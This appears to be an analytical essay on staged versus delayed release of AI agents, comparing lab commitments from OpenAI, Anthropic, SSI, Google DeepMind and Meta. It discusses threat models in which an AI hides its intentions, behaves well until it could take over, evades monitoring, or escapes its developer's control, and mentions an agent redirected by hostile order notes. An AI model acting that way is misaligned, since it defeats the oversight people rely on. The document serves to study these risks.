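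But the same estimate weakens the case for holding agents back. If the final prize is that large, investors will fund research before there are any products, as they have for Safe Superintelligence. A company that held back its agents would remove only its own contribution to the race, and its rivals might win the customers instead. *Superintelligent Agents* itself concludes that only global coordination can solve the problem.

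A developer that waits could also release its system gradually. Sutskever said he would release a superintelligence gradually even if he went straight to building one, and that the only question is what comes out first. He imagines something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but is eager to learn to be a programmer or a doctor, so deployment would include a period of trial and error. Patel noted that copies of such a system could learn every job at once and combine what they had learned. A gradual release could then produce a superintelligence quite quickly, and the developer would have had no experience with weaker agents in public use.

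### Whether the lessons carry over

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no amount of experience with weak systems can show that a strong one is safe. Their book distinguishes two periods, "Before" and "After". In the first, an AI can neither kill everyone nor resist people's attempts to change its goals. In the second, it would succeed if it tried, so it must never try. Developers can test only in the first period, but the results have to hold in the second.

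An AI that correctly believes it would lose a fight has a reason to behave well, whatever its goals are, but it may not have that reason once it could win. Text from the book's website, reproduced in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares testing an AI while it is weak to making a co-worker called Bob the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he should run the country. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and could still beat him up. Yudkowsky likewise argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether you can trust them with a billion.

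His examples from spaceflight show how testing can fail even without an opponent. NASA had experience from earlier missions and knew the physics very well when it built the Mars Observer probe, but it lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that leaking fuel and oxidiser vapours had built up during 11 months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. Ground tests couldn't fully reproduce those conditions. With the Viking 1 lander, engineers could correct mistakes by sending software updates by radio. In 1982 an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another. A plan to fix an AI after release can fail in the same way if the fault affects the means of fixing it.

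An alignment researcher in the discussion of *A non-review* replies that there will be many generations of AI, each somewhat more capable than the last and given more responsibility, with tasks growing from minutes to days and then months. Nobody would notice a problem only if all these systems hid their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher expects increasingly large failures along the way. People might explain them away, but then humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all".

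Critics in the same discussion respond that the failures people notice come from AIs that reveal themselves too early, and that a more capable AI would see this as a bad strategy. Developers can correct every case they catch and still know little about the ones they missed. The decisive test of their monitoring comes only when an AI can take over, and they can't repeat that test if the monitoring fails.

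Christiano has accused Yudkowsky of confusing two claims: that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they can learn nothing from experiments before it. Yudkowsky rejects the second claim in *Irretrievability*. Earlier probes did help the Mars Observer get most of the way to Mars, he says, but they didn't teach NASA enough. As a reply to the essay points out, the remaining disagreement is about how much of what developers learn from earlier experiments carries over to the critical try, and the essay doesn't settle that. Analogies can't show how much does, and another commenter offers one for the other side, noting that a machine built in America usually works in Australia even though nobody tested it there.

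Evidence from current models could narrow the disagreement. One critic wants models to fail almost no safety tests within their present abilities before developers build stronger ones. Another warns that driving a measured failure rate to zero may just hide the failures. It would be more informative to correct a fault in one generation of agents, then test whether the same method works on the next in situations the developer never trained on. Repeated success would support releasing agents in steps, though it wouldn't show what happens when an AI first has a real chance of taking over. A review in Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven and lists what will happen before the first superhuman system among the open questions.

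Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, their objection doesn't favour waiting. A company that waits has to cross the same gap with less experience, and they want nobody to cross it with anything like today's understanding. The objection favours waiting only if experience from earlier releases does harm, for instance by making developers overconfident. Yudkowsky thinks this happened to the French generals who used the lessons of the First World War to design the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts that Germany bypassed by going through the Ardennes forest.

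### A toy example with five stages

How much staging helps depends heavily on how much each release teaches. The numbers here are only an illustration. A company releases agents in five stages, and a failure would cause harm of 1 at the first stage, then 3, 9, 27 and 81. The first release has a 20% chance of failing. Each later release goes ahead whatever happened before, but what the company has learned halves the chance of failure each time. Expected harm is the chance of each failure times its size, added up:

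0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.05 × 9 + 0.025 × 27 + 0.0125 × 81 ≈ 2.6

A company that waits and releases only the last system, which has a 20% chance of failure, has an expected harm of 0.2 × 81 = 16.2. If the company releases in stages and learns nothing from them, the expected harm is 24.2, because it adds four smaller risks to the same large one.

| Strategy | Chance of failure at the last stage | Expected harm |
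|---|---|---|
| Five stages, no learning | 20% | 24.2 |
| Five stages, chance falls by about 11% each time | about 13% | 16.2 |
| Five stages, chance falls by 20% each time | about 8% | 11.2 |
| Five stages, chance halves each time | 1.25% | 2.6 |
| Single release | 20% | 16.2 |

Staging therefore does as well as waiting if each stage cuts the next one's chance of failure by about 11%, a modest requirement if lessons carry over at all.

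Under the transfer-of-lessons objection, if the chance of failure halves with each stage up to the fourth but returns to 20% at the fifth because none of the lessons apply, the expected harm from staging is 17.8, slightly more than from a single release. Sutskever's gradual straight shot is a middle option. If the company starts at the fourth stage with a 20% chance of failure and halves it for the fifth, the expected harm is 13.5.

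Even a company that never improves its agents can reduce expected harm by stopping. If it gives up for good after the first failure, its expected harm is only 11.2, because it has just a 41% chance of reaching the fifth stage. This assumes that the company would really stop, and that an agent which is going to fail badly has some chance of failing earlier. The second assumption would be false for an AI that behaved well until it could take over.

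The example understates the case for waiting by assuming that a company learns nothing in-house. If private testing brought a single release's chance of failure below about 3.3%, waiting would do better than releasing in stages with halved risks. The example also counts no benefits, although useful agents would help people during the early stages, and a company that waits or gives up withholds that help.

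Rivals might release dangerous agents while the careful company waits. But if the company releases agents in stages, its early products might earn enough to start a race that leaves everyone less time to learn between stages.

Irreversible harm is the hardest omission to fix. Scoring the worst outcome at 81 means treating it as a larger version of the first, something people could recover from. If the last failure would kill everyone, few people would accept a 1.25% chance of it just because the average looks good, and they might reasonably refuse both strategies.

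### A general system that never becomes an agent

A developer could instead try to build a general system and leave agency out permanently. *Superintelligent Agents*, by Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. The paper argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals, and "affordances", meaning things a system can do in the world. A Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would only estimate probabilities.

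The system would have two parts. A world model would produce theories that might explain the available data and weigh them by how likely they are. An inference machine would take a question and a possible answer, and use the theories to estimate the probability that the answer is true. For example, a researcher could ask whether a compound lowers blood pressure and get a probability of 0.7 for "yes". The system would carry nothing over to the next question.

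Given the theories and the data, each question would have one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effect on the world. Bengio and his colleagues accept that real neural networks only approximate this, and they expect the approximation to improve with more computing power. Forecasts pose another problem, because predicting an election can change how people vote. To avoid this, they propose asking what would happen in an imagined world where the system doesn't exist or has no influence.

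The obvious objection is that anyone could turn this system into an agent with a short loop, as with a language model. The loop would have the system estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal, then carry out the one most likely to succeed. *Superintelligent Agents* concedes this and says a user might even do it by accident.

Its answer is to use another copy of the Scientist AI as a guard. The guard would estimate the probability that a question or answer leads to harm, and block it if that probability exceeded a set limit. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, for example, it would block an action with an estimated 1 in 200 chance of causing serious harm. The guard would need to be at least as capable as the system it checks. Bengio and his co-authors say that technical measures would not be enough without supporting laws and treaties.

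This kind of guard could work well against ordinary users, who reach the system only through its developer. It wouldn't stop a thief who copied the system and removed the guard, or a developer who decided that an agent would be more profitable. So a Scientist AI doesn't remove the economic pressure that Gwern described, and someone would still have to resist it.

The design would still have an advantage over an ordinary model that a company had stopped from acting. Developers currently train their models to pursue goals, and may give them unintended ones. An agent built from a Scientist AI would get its goal from the person who wrote the loop. That person could be malicious or state the goal badly, but there would be less reason to fear that the system had a hidden goal of its own.

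All of this depends on whether anyone can build a non-agentic system good enough to compete. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation, to work on the idea. The long-term plan in *Superintelligent Agents* is to train a Scientist AI from scratch, but the short-term plan is to adapt a leading model as a guard for other companies' agents. Such a guard would work alongside staged release. For example, a bank could let an agent make small payments, have the guard check each one, and raise the limit only after comparing the guard's estimates with what happened.

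## What the laboratories say they will do

Safe Superintelligence announced in 2024 that it would wait for a finished general model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all argued for releasing in stages, and Meta has published conditions for release without committing to an order of release. Most of these promises concern "models" or "systems" in general, so a company could keep them and still give its agents far more freedom from one release to the next.

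### OpenAI and iterative deployment

Sam Altman explained OpenAI's policy in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023, about three months after the company released ChatGPT. He wrote that OpenAI wanted to deploy successively more powerful systems and gain experience running them, because a gradual transition to AGI would be better than a sudden one. He argued that people and governments would have time to see the benefits and harms for themselves, and that OpenAI would have fewer problems to solve correctly on the first attempt.

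He also applied the overhang argument to hardware instead of agents. If AGI came early, it would have less spare computing power to use, so its further improvement would probably be slower and easier to manage. This argument supports building AGI soon as well as releasing it gradually, and a company that sells AI has commercial reasons to favor both.

OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the harms began to outweigh the benefits, for instance if deployment helped malicious people or sped up an unsafe race. Altman didn't name a measurement that would trigger this change, so outsiders can't tell how close the company has come to making it. He also suggested that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and might agree to limit how fast they increase computing power, two ideas that came up again in 2026.

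In March 2025 OpenAI said it no longer expected AGI to arrive in one dramatic moment and now saw it as a continuous process of small improvements, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. It therefore planned to learn about safety from current systems instead of preparing for theoretical future ones. OpenAI also came to regard its 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, an early language model, as too cautious, though its former head of policy research disputes this.

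If OpenAI is right that progress is continuous, there is no finished general model to wait for. But even if progress is smooth, lessons from earlier systems may not transfer to later ones, because an AI that improved by the same small amount every month could still, in one of those months, become able to copy itself out of its developer's control.

According to reporting cited by The Decoder, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable tasks and generates at least $100 billion in profit. Taken literally, this definition also implies release before AGI, because a system could qualify only after OpenAI had been selling it for some time.

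### Where OpenAI makes its decisions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, specifies what would stop a release, which a policy of releasing successive systems doesn't do. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, but it can't block a launch by itself because the company's leadership can accept or reject its recommendations. A committee of the board oversees the decisions.

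These levels mostly concern the harm a model could help cause, such as a biological or cyber attack. OpenAI's April 2025 version listed long-range autonomy only as a research area, with no level that would hold back a release. OpenAI does have a limit that depends on agency, but only for cybersecurity. Its *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, explains why Astra became the first model that the company rated Critical in that field. Given suitable tools, Astra can discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out attacks on them "without a person guiding each step". A model with the same knowledge that needed guidance at every step would not fit this description.

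OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists loss of control as a separate risk. Loss of control means being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and it includes a model acting on its own in ways that would count as extortion or theft if a person did them. OpenAI writes that its risk assessment "may" take place throughout a model's lifecycle, including during development, which is weaker than promising that it will.

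OpenAI's post of 18 November 2026 comes closest to a policy of staged release. It separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post, describes how the stages differ. During research, the model works in isolated environments. During internal deployment, staff use it for their ordinary work, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. External deployment adds many more users and kinds of task, including users who are trying to make the model do harm.

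Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review has to assess both the model and its safeguards. For internal use, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and how easily people can monitor it. Some of these tests replay records of work that staff did with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. What OpenAI learns from internal use helps it decide whether to release the model publicly. Outside testers also examine the most capable models. If the evidence falls short of its standard, OpenAI may stop training or drop the release.

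These steps change what the model can reach and who can use it, so they concern agency even though OpenAI presents them as a way to manage models. But they don't always go from less agency to more. OpenAI says that research sometimes involves larger set-ups than any public release. Its example, 日本時事新聞 reports, is a group of 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about how fluids flow. The public may therefore receive a system with considerably less power to act than one the company has already run. A review before internal deployment would come too late to prevent harm from agents like these.

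OpenAI addressed this earlier stage in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced models). Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Because reinforcement learning on tasks gives a model much of its agency, this is the OpenAI policy that bears most directly on when agents become more capable, including agents never released to customers.

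OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, partly because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. This is awkward for a company that relies on iterative deployment, since evidence about one level may be incomplete for the next. The requirement for new documentation before each run makes sense for the same reason.

The rules may soon change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a test. In November, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI said that requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training would slow its releases but make it more confident in their safety. Outsiders can at least check whether releases slow down, although a slower schedule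 could have many other causes.

### Anthropic's case for adding agency early

In October 2024 Anthropic released computer use, a feature that let Claude 3.5 Sonnet look at screenshots, move a cursor, click and type. The model could then operate software made for people, so the feature increased its agency more than its general knowledge.

In *Developing a computer use model*, Anthropic explained why it introduced computer use with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under its safety policy at the time, the model needed only AI Safety Level 2 protections, the level for models that don't yet pose catastrophic risks. Later models might need level 3 or 4, and computer use could make their risks worse. Anthropic judged that it was probably better to introduce computer use straight away, and start dealing with its safety problems before the stakes were too high, than to add it for the first time to a much more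 dangerous model.

A company can build a very capable model that operates a computer in two ways. It can give computer control to a weak model and then improve the model, or it can improve the model first and connect it to a computer afterwards. The first way lets the company learn how web pages can trick the model while the model is still too clumsy to do much damage. Claude was clumsy, completing 14.9% of the tasks on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer work, compared with over 70% for people.

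This is the clearest argument any of the five companies has made for giving models agency before their general ability is complete. It combines the case for learning from small failures with Christiano's point about using up an overhang. Anthropic's account of the training also suggests that such an overhang existed. The company trained Claude on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and was surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software.

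The October 2024 argument gets weaker as models improve. A company that wants to give an agent a new power today, such as control over large payments, has to give it to a model that may already pose serious risks. The argument would then imply that the company should have added that power years ago, and a developer could use the same reasoning to rush out every kind of agent while its models were still weak. Anthropic was also explaining a decision about only one feature. It did not promise to introduce later powers early, or to hold back any that it failed to introduce early.

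### The straight shot and its revision

Safe Superintelligence, or SSI, announced itself in June 2024 as the first "straight-shot" laboratory, with safe superintelligence as its only goal and product. Ilya Sutskever told Bloomberg that the company would do nothing else until it had built a safe superintelligence. The founders planned to increase AI's capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead of them, and they said their business model would protect this work from short-term commercial pressure.

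SSI's "straight shot" promise applies only to products, so the company could train agents and improve them in-house in dozens of small steps and still keep the promise. The founders also gave no test for whether safety was ahead of capabilities. They did commit to not releasing weaker versions, so the public would get no experience with them.

By November 2025 Sutskever was less sure. When Dwarkesh Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "Maybe". That left open whether SSI would sell anything earlier. He also expected to release even a finished superintelligence gradually, so the main remaining difference from OpenAI would be how capable SSI's first public system was.

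In July 2026, SSI and NVIDIA (2026) announced a partnership that includes an investment from NVIDIA and access to new hardware that would give SSI about ten times as much computing power. Their press release still describes SSI as a straight-shot lab with "one goal and one product". That wording is in the standard company description at the end, which firms often reuse without much thought, so it is weaker evidence of Sutskever's intentions than his long answer to Patel. The press release gives no date or condition for releasing anything.

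A month later, the Israeli newspaper Globes reported in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) that SSI was about to release a language model. It attributed this to Gavin Baker, whose fund has invested in SSI, and said the launch would come by early the following week. Sutskever had not commented. Globes also cited a researcher in Toronto who had tried an impressive model from a company he didn't name. Hearsay about timing and a model from an unnamed company are not enough to conclude that SSI has abandoned its plan.

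Globes also describes pressure from SSI's investors, who reportedly want to see progress towards a product. It puts the company's total funding at $7 billion, more than twice the figure Patel gave in 2025.

If SSI sold a language model before it had built superintelligence, it would be abandoning its 2024 plan. The sale could still fit what Sutskever said in 2025, particularly if the rumours about the model's design are true. According to Globes, the model updates its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, while it reads. Such a model would resemble the eager 15-year-old Sutskever described, who has to learn a job after starting it. The design would also make staged release harder, because after six months of work the model might behave differently from the version that was reviewed for safety before release.

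### Google DeepMind and Meta

When Google announced Gemini 2.0 in December 2024 as a model for the "agentic era", it said it was taking an "exploratory and gradual" approach to agents, with research prototypes and selected testers. One prototype, Project Mariner, operated a web browser. It could type, scroll and click only in the tab the user had open, and it asked for confirmation before sensitive actions such as a purchase. Google's commitment covers both what an agent may do and how many people can use it. Google didn't say what it would need to learn before removing the confirmations or letting the agent work unattended.

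*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Rohin Shah and his colleagues published in April 2025, gives Google DeepMind's reasons for expecting a gradual approach to work. They assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general ability won't jump suddenly when computing power and research effort increase gradually. If this holds, developers can test their safety methods on each system and find mistaken assumptions as they go.

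The assumption is about inputs, such as computing power and research effort, and it allows progress to be very fast in calendar time. If each doubling of these inputs brings a similar improvement and takes a year, the developer has a year to study each new system. If AI takes over much of the research and cuts the doubling time to a month, the improvements are the same size but the developer has only a month to study each system. A company could then release every system in order and learn very little between releases.

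Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also sets conditions for releases. The September 2025 version requires a safety case review before the public launch of a model that reaches a "critical capability level". For models with advanced abilities in AI research, it extended the reviews to large internal deployments. This extension, which is similar to OpenAI's later policy, addresses the danger that the most consequential agents will work inside the company that made them.

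Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 covers dangerous models in general. Meta says it will not release a model that would substantially help someone carry out a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack until the risk has been reduced. It says it will stop developing a model that would make possible an attack nobody could otherwise carry out, if it can't reduce the risk enough. The framework has no separate threshold for autonomy either.

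In *Personal Superintelligence*, an open letter from July 2025, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg describes an AI that understands each person's goals and helps achieve them. He promises to be careful about what Meta makes open source but doesn't say whether the assistant's freedom to act would grow in steps. This omission matters more for Meta than for a company that keeps all its models on its own servers, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can put the model in a new scaffold and give it any permissions. The developer can publish a stronger model later but can't withdraw the first one if something goes wrong.

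Meta's most specific statement about agency is the *Agents Rule of Two*, security guidance from October 2025. An agent may have no more than two of these three properties in a single session without supervision: it reads material that an attacker could have written, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. The refund agent from the earlier example has all three, because it reads order notes written by customers, looks up their accounts and sends money. Under Meta's rule, a person or some other reliable check would have to approve the refunds. Alternatively, the shop could stop the agent from reading the notes.

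Meta presents the rule as necessary until developers can reliably detect and refuse hidden instructions, which is an unusually clear condition for giving agents more freedom. But the rule is advice on building secure agents and doesn't commit Meta to a release schedule. It also doesn't limit the length or scope of a task, so an agent could work alone for a month as long as it lacked one of the three properties.

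### The 2026 proposals to pace development

A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. To address this problem, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

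Altman promised the same on 12 September. OpenAI's agreements with four assessors followed on 16 November, though thezvi considers them narrower than the pledge. The initial assessments focus on models during training and internal use. Apollo Research, for example, will have a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. The team will examine, among other things, whether training has rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions and whether models have tried to do this during internal use.

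On 30 November, Amodei presented proposals for laws on the pace of frontier development, according to the Greek trade site Infocom. Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it says it made independently of any safety incidents. Because the delay applies to pretraining, Anthropic could keep making its existing models into better agents in the meantime, which is the opposite of finishing a general system before giving it agency. OpenAI's two-week pause in August, by contrast, affected reinforcement learning. Each company may have stopped the work that was easiest to stop or that worried it most at the time.

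A few hours after Amodei's proposals, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want the industry to limit how far superintelligence can exceed human abilities. Companies would also have to show sufficient safeguards before building models beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

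This goes further than *Planning for AGI and beyond*. In 2023 Altman wanted society to experience each new system on the way to AGI. In 2026 he and Brockman argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was vastly beyond their understanding, and experience with weaker systems wouldn't remove that problem. According to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, Altman wrote that society would have to decide how much smarter than people it was comfortable letting AI become. He also called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. The post leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

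One detail it does give is how to measure progress. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the word that actually comes next a probability of p₁, the following one p₂, and so on for N words, then:

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

A model that assigned probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two words would have a perplexity of √(2 × 8) = 4. On average, this is equivalent to choosing between four equally likely words. Lower values mean better predictions. Real models predict fragments of words, and their perplexity depends on how they divide the text and which text they process.

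Perplexity measures the results of pretraining reasonably well but is a poor measure of agency. The SWE-agent scaffold made GPT-4 Turbo a far better programmer without changing its perplexity. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed shared measures of progress on 22 November. Infocom reports that he accepts that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories. OpenAI has published perplexity values for its own models, but it calculated them with internal code and outsiders can't verify them.

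The proposed condition for crossing the first threshold is more relevant to agents. Developers would have to show that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, and OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. An agent that has worked for three days and issued thousands of commands is usually much harder to monitor than a chatbot's reply. The rule could slow down agents in particular if regulators tested monitoring on long tasks, but if they tested it on short ones, a company could pass and then sell an agent that works for weeks.

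OpenAI says common standards would let a company be cautious without falling behind, and cites the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September. That argument is plausible, but it makes the new promises depend on other companies. OpenAI has asked its rivals to adopt limits, whereas Anthropic's six-week delay and its commitment to evaluators didn't require an agreement. Neither company has published rules for how long an agent may work alone or what evidence would justify letting it work longer.

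### The commitments compared

| Company and date | What it said | Condition | Agency or models in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2023 | It will release successively more powerful systems | It will change course if the harms of deployment outweigh the benefits | Models |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It will withhold High-capability models and require safeguards while developing Critical ones | Safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk | Models, with some agency in the definition of cyber risk |
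| OpenAI, September 2026 | Developers should document safety before continuing frontier reinforcement learning | Full safety cases remain an aspiration | Mostly agency |
| OpenAI, 18 November 2026 | It will hold reviews between research, internal and external deployment | The model and its safeguards must pass | Both |
| OpenAI, 30 November 2026 | The industry should limit capability relative to people | Developers must show sufficient safeguards before each threshold | Models |
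| Anthropic, October 2024 | It is introducing computer use early | Its models still need only level 2 safeguards | Agency |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | It will admit independent evaluators | None; it committed itself alone | Models |
| Anthropic, by November 2026 | It has delayed pretraining by six weeks | None stated | Models |
| SSI, June 2024 | It will sell nothing before safe superintelligence | Safety must stay ahead of capability | Models |
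| SSI, November 2025 | It may still take the straight shot, and would release the result gradually | Long timelines or the value of public experience could change the plan | Models |
| Google, December 2024 | It will develop agents gradually, with selected testers and user confirmations | None stated for widening access | Agency |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It will review safety cases before launch and before some internal uses | The model has reached a critical capability level | Models |
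| Meta, February 2025 | It will withhold high-risk models and stop developing critical-risk ones | It resumes if it can reduce the risk enough | Models |
| Meta, October 2025 | Unsupervised agents should have at most two of three risky properties | The rule applies until developers can reliably detect hidden instructions | Agency |

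## How well leaders' statements predict what their companies do

In cases outsiders can check, AI companies have mostly moved in the direction their leaders announced, though often less far than the leaders' words implied. They have also withdrawn promises that became burdensome. Promises about releasing agents in stages are especially hard to judge because much of what they cover happens inside the company. Readers can still learn a good deal from how a leader words a promise.

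### Four checks on a statement

A leader's statement is easier to check against what the company does if the leader has defined the terms. Around the release of Astra in September 2026, Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI would not accept a decline in its ability to monitor its models' alignment "beyond a certain level", according to an article that the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva reposted. This would be a useful limit on agents, but Pachocki didn't give the level, so no measurement could show that OpenAI had passed it.

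A leader's promise is easier to check if it carries a date. SSI has never said when it will release anything, so no delay can count as a broken promise. Altman has forecast an internal AGI by the end of 2026, but OpenAI decides whether that forecast has come true.

It also matters whether outsiders can check that a company kept its word. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Jan Leike, who had helped lead that research, later said the company hadn't kept the promise. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that Altman responded by reaffirming the promise, but he described it as at least 20% of the company's computing resources for safety. The two versions can differ greatly. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold after the first promise, a fifth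 of the original amount would be only 2% of the new total. OpenAI could have settled the dispute by publishing its figures and saying what it counted as safety work.

The last check is whether breaking the promise would have serious consequences. A leader who abandons a promise made on social media mostly risks embarrassment. OpenAI made much firmer commitments when it wanted permission to restructure as a public benefit corporation. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained in return. The group thinks the most important is a duty on directors to consider only OpenAI's mission in safety and security decisions. If OpenAI ignored that duty, it would have to answer to both states.

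A promise can do well on all four checks and still be weak evidence of restraint, because the company may have planned to do the same thing anyway. Promises are most informative when keeping them would cost the company money and breaking them would cost it even more.

### What leaders gain by speaking

Leaders who are raising money have a reason to emphasize how much their company's AI will soon be able to do. Formosa Deportiva reports that in September 2026 OpenAI was working towards a stock-market listing that it hoped would value it at more than $850 billion, and that a listing could have valued Anthropic at $2 trillion. Investors at those prices are paying mostly for future profits, so it helps a leader to present the latest model as the start of something enormous. But investors also worry about accidents and lawsuits, which gives leaders a reason to talk about safety too.

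Leaders also speak to the researchers they want to hire and keep, many of whom worry about what they are building. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counts 1,224 employees of leading AI companies who signed a 2026 letter about pacing the automation of AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. That was fairly easy to do, since the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort and didn't ask either company to slow down alone.

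Leaders' private assurances to staff can also be poor predictors of what their companies do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety" and put less effort into shipping new products. Sherry reports in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* that, by Kokotajlo's account, Altman claimed to agree but very little changed. This is one person's account of a private conversation. But employees are among the few people who can see whether a company keeps its promises, and clauses in OpenAI's confidentiality agreements once put their vested shares at risk if they spoke publicly. Altman said OpenAI removed those clauses in May 2024.

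The prospect of regulation gives companies a reason to make voluntary promises, which their leaders may hope will make a strict law look unnecessary. ITPro reports that OpenAI announced its embedded assessors shortly after California sued it over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord.

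Some companies ask lawmakers to impose duties on AI developers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish regular risk reports and have at least one independent evaluator review them. If adopted, these rules could burden rivals that don't already do this work, but they would also make Anthropic's own promises harder to abandon.

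Rivalry can lead companies' leaders to promise more and can make those promises harder to keep. Altman pledged to admit embedded evaluators in response to the same pledge from Anthropic. Carrying out the pledge was much harder than making it, because OpenAI had to open its internal systems to outsiders. The negotiations took two months and produced a smaller arrangement than he had pledged.

### A score for the White House commitments

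The most systematic evidence on whether companies keep their promises concerns eight voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. They cover testing models for dangers, sharing information, protecting model weights, rewarding people who report flaws, labelling AI-generated media, publicly reporting models' abilities and limits, studying risks to society, and using AI to address major social problems.

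Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They searched for documents that each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6% of them. The whole team then discussed the rest.

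The average score was 53.3%, or 16 of the 30 indicators. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Amazon and Meta both scored 66.7%, and Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed a year later than the others.

Scores varied greatly with the kind of promise. All 16 companies published what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the US government, and only they had tested their models for every danger on the White House's list, which included control of autonomous systems.

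Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on the commitment to model weight security, and none scored full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The higher figure can't be right, because the average would be only 20.8% even if the other five companies had each met two of the three indicators.

A zero may mean that a company kept its promise but published nothing about it, which is quite likely for security, where publishing details could help an attacker. A high score doesn't rule out contradictory conduct, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company was also doing something that contradicted them. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

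Wang and colleagues also could not tell what the companies would have done without the commitments. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed two months later. They suspect that the early signatories were already behaving more in line with the commitments. If so, signing predicted behaviour fairly well but did not cause it.

These scores suggest only that companies usually publish evidence for the parts of their public promises that are easy or good for business, and much less for the rest. None of the eight commitments covers how much freedom agents should have or in what order to release them, so the only evidence on those questions comes from individual cases.

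### GPT-2 and the judgement of past caution

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly convincing paragraphs. It published only a small version because it worried that people would use the model to generate deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November.

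This promise does well on most of the checks. OpenAI said in February that it would discuss its approach again within six months, and anyone could see whether the larger versions were available to download. The promise was weakest on definition, because OpenAI didn't say how much evidence of misuse would stop the full release. Keeping it also required little sacrifice, since OpenAI had no product based on GPT-2 to sell.

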